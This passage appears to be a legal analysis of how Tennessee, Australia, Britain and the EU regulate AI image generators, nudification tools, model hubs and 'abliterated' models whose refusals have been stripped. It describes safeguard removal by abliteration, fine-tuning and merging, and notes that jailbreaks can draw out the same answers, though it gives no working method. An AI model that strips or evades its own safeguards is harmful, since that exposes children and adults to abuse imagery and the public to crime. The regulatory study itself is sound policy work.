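None of the appeals rulings on code binds the Eighth Circuit, so xAI's appeal could produce the first authoritative ruling on free speech and generative AI. The court could also decide the appeal solely on whether three months was too long to wait.

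### Tennessee's law on abuse-image software

Most states that have legislated on AI-generated child sexual abuse material punish people for the images and not for the software. Tennessee also punishes people for the software, under a 2025 law that makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or technology specifically designed to create, or help create, such material. Britain has created comparable offences.

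The words "knowingly" and "specifically designed" make this law much narrower than Minnesota's. It would cover an adapter trained to produce abuse images, but not ordinarily Stable Diffusion or an image model that had only lost its filter, even if some users made abuse images with it. A redistributor that copied thousands of files automatically could say it did not know what one of them contained, though it could hardly say so after a complaint. Section 230 would still give a hub a defence, because this is a state crime, not a federal one.

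The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that sexual images of real children have no constitutional protection. When a tool undresses a photograph of a real girl, the resulting image harms her in a similar way. Software that invents children is a harder case, because in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not obscene. A defendant could argue that Tennessee's law reaches software for making such images, but most of what the software produced would probably be obscene, and obscenity is also unprotected.

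Minnesota could fix much of its law by borrowing Tennessee's wording and requiring a lack of consent. The revised law would cover specialist nudification apps and adapters but would probably miss Grok, which wasn't designed specifically for nudification. The attorney general's office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

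## Australia's rules for model distribution platforms

Australia regulates the hubs that distribute models, whereas Minnesota and Tennessee have banned tools that make certain sexual images. An Australian industry standard in force since 22 December 2024 explicitly covers "model distribution platforms" and gives them duties towards users in Australia, whatever country they operate from. Most of these duties concern child sexual exploitation and terrorism. The regulator, eSafety, can enforce them without finding a victim or proving that a particular model caused an injury.

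eSafety wrote the standard itself after rejecting the industry's version. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft codes for their own part of the industry, and eSafety registers the ones that protect the public well enough. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), it refused the draft code for websites, apps and online storage in May 2023 because the draft lacked "appropriate community safeguards". The difference between a code and a standard affects enforcement. If a service breaches a code, eSafety may order it to comply and can seek a penalty if it disobeys. For a breach of a standard, eSafety can go straight to court.

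### Which services count

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a model distribution platform in two parts. The service must have "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models", and it must let users upload models. Hugging Face and Civitai clearly meet both conditions. Ollama's registry probably does too, since users can publish models there. A developer's own download page does not if nobody else can upload to it, and neither does a personal website on which a producer posts de-aligned models.

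Producers and redistributors who upload to a hub are not platforms either. The standard affects them only through the terms the hub must impose.

The hub's service includes a model and its model card, but not a picture that someone makes at home with a downloaded model, except under the rules on complaints. A hub that also lets visitors run models on the site, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, is still a model distribution platform under the standard and avoids the stricter rules for "high impact" generative AI services. Those services must prevent their models from producing child exploitation or pro-terror material and must test them regularly. A vendor that runs a de-aligned model for its customers without operating a hub has no such exemption, and could fall under the stricter rules unless its controls made the risk immaterial.

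### What a platform must do

Under section 13(3) of the standard, a hub's terms of use must require the account holder to have taken, for each model, "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The terms must also reserve the hub's right to suspend or delete a model that someone has used in this way. An uploader who ignores the clause breaches a contract with the hub but does not breach the standard.

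The clause applies to every upload, including copies. An account like mradermacher, which compresses other people's models in bulk, would have to show what it had done to reduce the risk, or perhaps that the original producer had done enough.

Under section 13(5), a hub that becomes aware of a breach of this clause must enforce its rights "in an appropriate way". If eSafety takes the hub to court, the hub has to produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate. Hugging Face could decline to tell a journalist why it had removed one model and left a similar one online, but it could lose an Australian court case if it did not explain how it had handled a model covered by the clause.

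Section 15(4) applies even when the uploader has broken no rule. If a hub becomes aware that an account holder, or anyone in Australia, has used one of its models to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. This duty can arise even if the person ran the model on a private computer. American law has no clear equivalent, and an American claimant who wanted a model deleted would probably fail under Section 230.

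Unlike these duties, section 22(2) does not depend on the hub's awareness. It requires a hub to have systems and processes that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use its service for child exploitation or pro-terror material, and to use technology for this where appropriate. But the standard does not require hubs to scan for known child abuse images or to employ enough trained safety staff. Photo-storage services must do both, unless scanning is impracticable, so in these respects they have heavier duties than a hub that distributes image generators.

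Under section 11, whether a measure is "appropriate" depends on how serious the material is, how far the measure would reduce the risk, and whether it is proportionate, given the service's scale and reach. A hub might persuade eSafety that gating is enough for a general-purpose image model that one person has misused, but it would struggle to make that argument for an adapter trained to produce abuse images.

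### Which models the duties cover

If a student in Melbourne uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a 14-year-old classmate and her parents tell the hub, section 15(4) requires the hub to act, even if the developer built the model for illustrating books. A criminal in Sydney might use the GLM-5.3 derivative that dealignai advertises for offensive cybersecurity to lock a hospital's records. If the hospital tells the hub, section 15(4) does not require the hub to act, because ransomware is neither child exploitation material nor pro-terror material.

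The rules depend on the subject of a model's output, not on whether it makes pictures or text. eSafety defines child exploitation material to include written descriptions, and pro-terror material to include instructions for a terrorist act. A language model that has lost all its refusals may well write either, and removing that safeguard is hard to describe as a step to minimise the risk. A producer could reduce this problem by keeping the refusals on those two subjects and removing only the ones about hacking. The standard's model-specific duties would then barely apply to the model, even though it was still very useful to criminals.

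These rules also give adults little protection. They do not cover an adapter that makes nude images of a congresswoman, because she is not a child. The video model of an actress that Hugging Face left online in 2025 is more likely to be covered, since its description alluded to a film released when she was 15, and the definition includes a person who "is, appears to be or is described as a child".

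Other parts of the standard are wider but do not require hubs to act against malware. The standard regulates "crime and violence material", which includes unjustified instruction in crime and might include a guide to deploying ransomware. A hub's terms must forbid using the service for such material, but the sections that require other services to respond to breaches involving it do not cover model distribution platforms.

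Section 13(5) may offer a way around this, because it also obliges a hub to enforce its own community standards, and Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code. Read literally, the section could let eSafety act if Hugging Face did nothing about a model it knew broke this rule. The argument is weak, because the standard's stated purpose is limited to the kinds of material it defines, and a court would consider that purpose when deciding what action was appropriate.

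eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) also gives model distribution platforms their own duties. It deals with pornography and other age-restricted material, so it does not cover malware either.

### GitHub's objections

The definition was in dispute within months. In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub that it considered the site a model distribution platform and doubted that it was complying. Emails that eSafety has since released show that its main concerns were that GitHub's terms probably lacked the clause about minimising risk and that the site still seemed to offer the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. eSafety cited research indicating that people had used the model to create child abuse material and that its training data had included such material.

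eSafety wrote that GitHub might have removed the original upload, but that "the same or substantially the same model" was still available. On this view, a hub that learns about the misuse of one file must also deal with near-identical copies. That would matter greatly for de-aligned models, which usually have several compressed versions under other accounts. Section 15(4) refers only to "a model" and does not specify whether a copy is the same model.

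GitHub replied on 24 May that it was not designed to distribute models. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes, whereas models are typically several gibibytes. A separate feature raises the limit to between 2 and 5 gibibytes, but GitHub said few people had adopted it. According to GitHub, people mostly use the site for code and documentation, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

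On 5 June eSafety replied that making models available need only be "a" purpose of the service, not a significant or predominant one. It said that GitHub Models, a feature that lets developers use a selection of AI models, was enough to meet this condition because the definition does not require the models to be downloadable. eSafety also said that GitHub allowed people to store models, even if it might be "ill-suited" to this, because users could split a model into several files or use GitHub's feature for large files.

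eSafety was right about file size. The definition contains no minimum, and some adapters fit under GitHub's ordinary limit. GitHub had a better answer on purpose. In its next reply, it said that GitHub Models was separate from the main site, that GitHub chose the models itself and did not host them, and that users could not add their own. eSafety had therefore found the purpose in one feature and the uploads in another. The two satisfy the definition together only if they belong to a single service.

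eSafety also argued that "models" includes supporting code, and even code for using models hosted elsewhere. It relied on its explanatory statement, which says that a platform's material includes content associated with its models. That supports treating such code as part of the service, but not as a model in its own right. If eSafety's reading were correct, the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub might count as models, and so might the source code of Heretic.

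In its last reply, GitHub raised a more basic objection, that it was a social media service. Developers follow one another there, contribute to each other's projects and hold discussions. Under the Online Safety Act, a social media service cannot also be a designated internet service, the broad category the standard covers. If GitHub is right, the standard does not apply to it at all. Hugging Face, which also has user accounts and public discussions, could try the same argument, although distributing models is much more central to what it does.

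GitHub also said that it could not detect misuse because it did not run the models. This is a fair point about deterring misuse, but it is weaker against section 15(4) because that section applies only once a hub has learned of the misuse. The released emails end with this reply, and neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

### Hugging Face's new terms

eSafety got a clearer result from Hugging Face. In November 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms of service after warnings that Australians were misusing models it hosted. Some had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to make child exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. The new terms contain the clause on minimising risk that section 13(3) requires.

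The clause covers all account holders, so Australian law has changed Hugging Face's contract with producers everywhere, including an American who uploads an abliterated model. Changing the terms is the easiest duty to meet, but enforcing them is harder for Hugging Face, which has tended to wait for complaints.

If it fails to do so, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the maximum is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company, with each unit then worth A$330. The unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics page *Penalty provisions*, so the maximum for a company works out to A$54.6 million for later breaches.

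These amounts apply to each contravention, but a court would rarely impose the maximum. eSafety can also issue a fine itself or ask a court for an injunction. Under its guidance, it generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents. A hub would be more likely to be sued for routinely ignoring complaints than for overlooking one abusive model, which would probably result in a letter.

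### Enforcement since 2025

eSafety does not appear to have taken formal action against any model hub, including Civitai. Its public enforcement has concentrated on nudification services, which run the models themselves and offer customers a finished product.

In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner issued a formal warning to a British company whose three nudification services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety said the company had marketed an option for "schoolgirl" images and that the services had featured in high-profile cases involving school students. The company withdrew the services from Australia, on 27 November according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology company*.

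In 2026 eSafety announced action against another major nudification service, which had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month as of March. This was eSafety's first use of the codes on age-restricted material against systemic non-compliance. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reported in June that three more services had withdrawn from Australia after eSafety required them to check users' ages. By then, seven of the services most used in Australia were offline or complying.

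Nudification websites are easier targets for enforcement than model hubs. Their purpose is obvious, and Australian visitors lose the tool when an operator blocks them, whereas someone who has downloaded an adapter from a hub keeps it. A hub could also probably comply by blocking a model only for users in Australia, since the standard applies only to the service provided to users there. Anyone who disguised their location could still download the model.

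### The law that may replace the standard

The standard may soon be repealed. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the Australian Parliament had passed a broader online safety law. A September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Department of Infrastructure, 2026), would repeal the industry codes and standards 12 months after the law received assent. If the final Act kept that timetable, the rules for model distribution platforms will remain in force until late 2027. The Act may differ from the draft. According to *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a page by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, the House of Representatives amended the bill before the committee examined it.

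Some of the new powers already apply. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used or designed mainly to generate fake nudes. Hugging Face as a whole would not qualify, because most of its models have nothing to do with nudity, but a single Space that undresses people in photographs might. In the draft, however, the notices required app stores to remove the app and search engines to stop linking to it. They did not require a hub to delete a model.

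The draft would replace the detailed standard with a requirement that anyone responsible for an online service ensure "a safe online environment" as far as is reasonably practicable. Those responsible include anyone in a position to exercise day-to-day control, so Nvidia could share the duty if its purchase of Hugging Face gave it that control. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, puts the maximum penalty at A$109 million, about twice the current maximum.

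The draft could also close the gap on malware. Its list of seriously harmful material includes anything that "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence", which could cover a model's directions for deploying ransomware. But the draft has no separate category for model hubs, and it would repeal the section that requires them to act when someone misuses a downloaded model. A hub could argue that weights are not instructions, and that it is responsible for the safety of its own site, not for what people generate on their own computers. eSafety could reply that the draft requires services to assess every reasonably foreseeable risk they pose in Australia, and that a hub offering a model advertised for writing ransomware can easily foresee that some people will use it for that purpose.

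## Britain's offences of supplying image generators

Britain has made it a crime to supply some image-generating models, and the site that stores the file can sometimes be liable as well as the person who uploads it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, contains two such offences. Section 72 covers tools for making child sexual abuse images and carries up to five years in prison. Section 99 covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults and carries up to three years. Only section 99 appears to be in force.

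Both offences apply to a "thing", which "includes a program, information in electronic form and a service". Model weights are clearly information in electronic form, so a British prosecutor doesn't have to argue that a file of numbers is software, as Minnesota's attorney general may have to. Both offences also cover things that facilitate the creation of images, so the maker of an adapter can't avoid liability by arguing that the adapter does nothing without a base model.

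### Section 72: child abuse images

Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and some drawings. Northern Ireland and Scotland get matching offences, although the Scottish one leaves out the drawings.

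Britain had already banned AI-generated child abuse images, but not the models that make them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered a web page linking to models that generate images of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024.

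The prosecution has to prove that somebody made or adapted the model to produce abuse images, not just that it can produce them, since many ordinary image models can. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes its target as offenders who optimise models for abuse. That statement does not bind a court, but it fits the wording of the offence. People who modify models have less reason to feel safe, because "adapt" is broad enough to cover fine-tuning, merging and abliteration. Liability depends on the purpose of the change, which a court could infer from the training data, the file name or the way they advertised the model.

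People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Those who possess one also have a defence if someone sent it to them without their asking and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Makers have neither defence, presumably because they know what they are building.

A bulk redistributor like mradermacher could say that it never looked at a particular file, but a title or model card that hinted at children would give it cause to suspect, whether or not anyone read it. This defence is harder still because a British defendant has to prove ignorance, whereas Tennessee's prosecutors must show that a defendant acted knowingly. Courts sometimes interpret wording like Britain's to mean that the defendant only has to produce some evidence of ignorance, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim.

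### Section 99: fake intimate images

Section 99 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A purported intimate image is, broadly, a fake that looks like a photograph of a real adult who is naked or in a sexual situation.

Section 99 does not cover possession, so someone who downloads an adapter for undressing women and never runs it commits no crime under it, though downloading one made for child abuse images would be a crime under section 72. Using the adapter on a woman without her consent is a separate offence. Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI generated sexual deepfakes* explains that, until recently, the criminal law covered people who shared sexual deepfakes but not people who only made them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought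 the offence of making them into force on 6 February.

A supplier is guilty under section 99 if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the thing was for making such images. The supplier's own account of its purpose is therefore not decisive. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026) records a government statement to Parliament that the offence would stop companies supplying tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images". The final version is broader because it also covers individuals and does not require a prosecutor to prove what the designer intended.

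The prosecutor also does not have to prove that anyone lacked consent. Instead, the supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. A company that let adults make nude pictures of themselves could rely on this defence if it checked their identity carefully. Minnesota's ban has no equivalent defence, which is one of xAI's main complaints about it.

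The defence is much harder to use for downloadable weights, because a producer can restrict who downloads a file and forbid abuse in the licence but cannot enforce either once people have the file. A strict court might say that keeping the weights private was a reasonable step, in which case almost no one who publishes a nudification model would have a defence. A more lenient court would consider only the steps open to someone who publishes files, such as removing nude pictures from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Even then, someone who has deliberately removed a model's protections against such images would struggle to establish the defence.

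Researchers have some protection under both sections. A person who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime has a defence, and the wording does not limit it to the police. Someone who built an undressing adapter to test a hub's filters could use this defence, but would have to prove that purpose. Staff of the intelligence agencies and of Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences. Ministers can also allow selected organisations to possess child abuse image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do.

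A defendant could not have either offence struck down on free-speech grounds, which is what xAI hopes to achieve in Minnesota. British judges can interpret a statute narrowly to protect freedom of expression, or declare it incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it.

### Which models the offences cover

The clearest case is an adapter trained to undress people in images, because a reasonable person would have no doubt about its purpose, particularly if the file name describes it. Its producer commits the section 99 offence by making it and again by uploading it, and a redistributor commits the offence by publishing a copy. The adapters on Hugging Face for making nude images of members of Congress would qualify, since a tool that depicts only one person is still a generator.

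Section 72 would not apply to the same adapter just because it also worked on a photograph of a child. The prosecution would need evidence that somebody made or adapted it for that use. That evidence could come from marketing, such as the "schoolgirl" option that led eSafety to criticise a British company in 2025. Since a "thing" includes a service, a company that marketed its service this way now could be charged under section 99, and also under section 72 once that section is in force.

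A general image model without its filters is harder to classify. Suppose a producer removes the filters from one and describes the result as "uncensored", with sample pictures of landscapes, battles and invented nudes. Section 72 probably does not apply, because the producer adapted the model to make anything, not specifically abuse images. Section 99 probably does not apply either, because pornography of invented adults does not show a real person, and most people would not assume that the model was for faking pictures of real people.

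The answer could depend on how the model is presented, even if the weights stay the same. If the model card showed nude images of celebrities, or recommended adapters for generating images of real women, a reasonable person might well conclude that the producer was offering a generator of fake intimate images. The model's abilities also matter, since one that edits photographs is easier to use against a real person than one that works only from written prompts. A producer who removed only the model's refusal to undress people would have little chance of passing it off as a general tool.

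The two offences matter very little for producers of abliterated text models because both concern images. A model that writes sexual stories about children falls outside them, whereas Australia's standard covers written material. A text model might help somebody write prompts for an image generator, which is arguably "facilitating" the creation of an image, but the prosecution would still have to show that this was the model's purpose.

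The law on "paedophile manuals" might also apply. It forbids possessing any item that contains advice about sexually abusing children, and section 75 of the 2026 Act will extend it to advice about creating abuse images. A prosecutor could argue that a language model contains such advice if it will give it on request. But abliteration adds no knowledge to a model, so on this argument the original would contain the same advice, and everyone with an ordinary language model on a laptop would possess a manual. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

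Britain has older offences that suit these models better. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply an article, including electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud. The producer of an ordinary abliterated model could argue that most people download it for lawful reasons. That argument would be much less convincing from dealignai, given how it advertises its model.

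### What a hub must do to stay exempt

Both sections exempt hosts on the same terms. A provider does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know at the time of upload that the file was a generator, and promptly removed the file or disabled access to it on finding out. The Act's definition of an internet service provider includes anyone who offers a service over the internet, so Hugging Face, Civitai and Ollama's registry can all use the exemption.

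The exemption mentions only "storing", but a court would very likely read it as also covering the supply of stored files to users. Read literally, it might not protect supply, which is a hub's main activity. But section 99 does not forbid possession, so a hub that stored a generator and never let anyone download it would not need an exemption from that section. The exemption is therefore useful only if it also covers supply.

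Complaints therefore matter far more in Britain than in the United States, where a hub usually keeps its Section 230 defence after someone tells it about a harmful file. If a journalist sent Hugging Face a list of deepfake models now, as Transformer did in 2025, the company would lose the exemption for every generator it knowingly left up. A prosecutor would still have to prove the offence, which might not be difficult for an adapter with an actress's name and "nude" in its title.

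The exemption depends on whether the hub knows what the file is, not on whether it realises that supplying the file is illegal. Knowledge also seems to be judged separately for each upload, so a complaint about one adapter would not by itself prove that the hub knew about a copy under another account, although eSafety took a stricter view of copies in its dispute with GitHub. The Act does not define "promptly". A court might look to the Act's 48-hour limit for platforms to take down a reported intimate image, described in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026).

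A hub that receives a complaint about an ambiguous model has an incentive to delete it, because keeping it could lead to a criminal investigation. The exemption may therefore lead hubs to remove more general-purpose image models than the offences themselves would.

Redistributors are less protected than hubs because they choose which files to publish, rather than storing information that a user gave them. Under section 72, a redistributor is guilty if it had cause to suspect what it was supplying, while a hub keeps its exemption until it actually knows.

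The exemption probably does not protect a hub that also runs the model. When a visitor uploads a photograph to one of Hugging Face's Spaces and gets back a nude, Hugging Face's computers have provided a service as well as stored a file, and the Act treats a service as a "thing" in its own right. Hugging Face could reply that a user wrote the application and that it only rents out the machine. This might persuade a court that the user was the supplier, at least until somebody complained. After that, Hugging Face would probably need the "all reasonable steps" defence, and a court would closely examine its position that it can't filter prompts or outputs across the whole site.

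Converting a file to another format is less risky. The Act's exemptions for transmitting and caching data apply only if the provider does not modify the data, but the hosting exemption has no such condition. Parliament seems to have accepted that hosts process what they store. A prosecutor could still argue that the converted file is the hub's own work and no longer "information provided by a user". A hub that automatically converts every upload has not adapted any of them for the purpose of making intimate images, so it would be hard to convict it as a maker. If the hub kept offering the converted copy after a complaint, it could be guilty as a supplier.

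Section 77 creates a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run, maintain or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. A hub that was only careless would not commit this offence. Like section 72, section 77 had not come into force by late August.

### Directors and suppliers abroad

If a company commits either offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Connivance means, roughly, knowing about the offence and letting it happen. Failing to notice a problem would not make a director guilty, even if they should have noticed it, but agreeing to leave an undressing adapter online after reading a complaint about it might. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months in prison also goes on the sex offenders' register.

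Tang (2026), in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, notes that section 250 of the Act also makes a company criminally liable if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within the manager's actual or apparent authority. The head of moderation at a large hub could well be a senior manager. A prosecutor might then secure a conviction against the hub based on that person's decision, without showing that the board knew about it.

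Both offences cover British nationals and companies wherever they act, so a British producer who uploads from Spain can still be prosecuted. Foreigners are harder to prosecute. English courts can try a case if a substantial part of the activity took place in England. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for racially inflammatory material on a Californian server, because they had written and uploaded it in England. An American who uploads an adapter in Ohio to a hub based in New York has done nothing in England, even if people there download it. The United States would also normally refuse to extradite someone for conduct that is not a crime under American law, and no federal statute bans the supply of nudification tools.

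The offences will therefore work best against producers in Britain and companies with staff or assets there. They may still influence foreign hubs, which have to consider their British users and employees. The European Union now also bans nudification systems.

### Enforcement so far

Nobody can be guilty under section 99 for something they did before 29 June 2026. But a person who leaves an older adapter online is arguably still offering to supply it, and each new download may be a fresh supply. Police forces received advice on the offence only on 15 October, when the government published the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Any prosecution begun since then would still be at an early stage, and no court appears to have interpreted the reasonable-person test.

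Section 255 of the Act provides that section 72 takes effect only when a minister sets a date. Tang wrote in May that the whole Act would take effect on 29 June, but section 72 was still not in force in late August. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* covered a group of offences from the Act that had recently taken effect. These concerned child abduction and extreme pornography and did not include section 72.

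Britain has therefore banned the supply of tools for faking nude pictures of adults before banning the supply of tools for making abuse images of children. In the meantime, prosecutors can use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit it. A person who sells a model trained on abuse images could hardly deny that belief. But the Act does not cover someone who only possesses such a model, and that person generally cannot be prosecuted for having it until section 72 begins.

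## The EU AI Act and people who strip a model's safeguards

Britain's offences apply to anyone who makes or supplies an image generator for abuse, including hobbyists, however little time they spent on it. The EU AI Act places most of its duties for AI models on the "provider". The European Commission considers that someone who strips a model's refusals normally becomes a provider only if they use a great deal of computing power, and abliteration uses very little. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. This ban applies regardless of how much computing power was used, but it probably does not cover a file of weights on its own.

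### Who counts as a provider

A provider is a person or organization that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, which alone can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, explains how it interprets this definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much computation. A model that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much computation its training took.

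The rules apply even to developers that are outside Europe or charge nothing. Uploading a model to a public hub can place it on the market, and the Commission treats the developer who uploads it, not the hub, as the provider. The provider of GLM-5.3-Flash is therefore Z.ai, not Hugging Face, which stores it.

The Act may not apply to a hobbyist, because it covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Someone who uploads one altered model for fun could argue that this was not commercial. But free supply can still count as commercial, so a start-up that gives away a model to advertise its paid service would struggle to make that argument.

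An ordinary provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties do not require the model to refuse any requests.

Safety duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

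A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. In its view, refusals only manage the risk, and a model with good refusals still poses it. This position is realistic for open-weight models because their refusals are easy to remove.

### What open-source developers are excused from

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply and they must meet all the obligations.

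To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a developer loses the exemption by limiting the model to research or non-commercial use, forbidding redistribution, requiring services with many users to get a further licence, or requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. A developer also loses it by charging for the model, and can lose it by collecting downloaders' personal data for any purpose except security, which matters to uploaders who gate their models. The MIT licence that Z.ai chose for Flash contains none of these restrictions.

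A developer may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate. It probably may not forbid removing a model's refusals, because the Commission expects the licence to let anyone modify the model freely and allows safety terms only on how people use it. A developer that banned abliteration in its licence could therefore face more paperwork than one that permitted it. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might interpret the allowance for safety terms broadly to avoid it.

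### The one-third test

Someone who alters another provider's model is a downstream modifier. The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model. Under the European Commission's test, this generally happens if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

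The Commission made the main threshold relative because training a larger model on the same text takes proportionately more computation. A fixed limit would be reached sooner by people modifying large models than by people making the same change to small ones.

Take a model with 27 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

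6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of this is about 8 × 10²³. A modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach it.

Now suppose that somebody abliterates the model, and runs 100,000 tokens through it to find the signal that produces refusals. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token:

2 × 27 billion × 100,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

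The person would need about 150 million times as much compute to become a provider, and about six million times as much to reach the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations.

The example assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, which many newer models do not. It also leaves out the computing for the edit itself, which is tiny by comparison. An automated program that tried many edits would use more computing, but even if it used a thousand times as much, the amount required would still be about 150,000 times larger. It is also doubtful that any of this computing counts as training. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to updating the weights, and a producer could argue that looking for refusals does not.

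Fine-tuning takes more computing than abliteration, but still far less than the threshold. The team that Sokhansanj cited spent under $200 fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model. If the developer had trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, the team would have had to spend millions of dollars on rented computing to reach the threshold.

At least for the largest models, someone who merges weights could become a provider even if the person who removed the refusals did not. When someone creates a systemic-risk model by combining weights, the Commission counts the computing used to train the original models. A person who merged an abliterated model with another version might therefore pass the one-third mark quickly, without training anything. The Commission does not expressly apply this counting rule to modifiers, and a court might well refuse to because the result would be odd.

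A redistributor like mradermacher is further still from being a provider. Compression involves no training to speak of, and somebody else developed the model.

### Whether removing refusals is a "significant change"

The one-third figure is only an indicator. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it accepts that each case needs its own assessment. Its guidelines bind only the Commission itself, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Someone could therefore argue that a person who abliterates a model becomes a provider, however little computing power it takes.

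This argument is weak on generality and capabilities, because an abliterated model can do the same range of tasks as before and has learned nothing new. A jailbreak can often get the same answers from the unaltered model, which suggests that it already had the capability. That weakens the possible reply that removing a refusal adds a capability in practice because nobody could use it before.

Systemic risk is more promising, because if a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a copy without them is presumably more dangerous, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest. The Commission also draws on the EU product law principle that a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its "original performance, purpose or type", and producers abliterate a model to change how it performs.

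But this argument applies only to models that already pose systemic risk. Training the 27-billion-parameter model took about a quarter of the computing at which the Act presumes such a risk, so unless the Commission designated the model, it would have no systemic risk to increase.

The Commission's reasons for the threshold also count against the argument. The Commission holds large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. Any open-weight developer can foresee abliteration. This implies that the developer of a systemic-risk model should address stripped copies in its risk assessment before it releases the weights. The developer might also have to report serious harm done with a stripped copy, because the Commission's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a model causes indirectly.

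The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and equates those circumstances with exceeding the one-third threshold. A producer could reasonably rely on this, and the Commission would have trouble fining one who did. The better view for now is that abliterating a model does not make anyone a provider.

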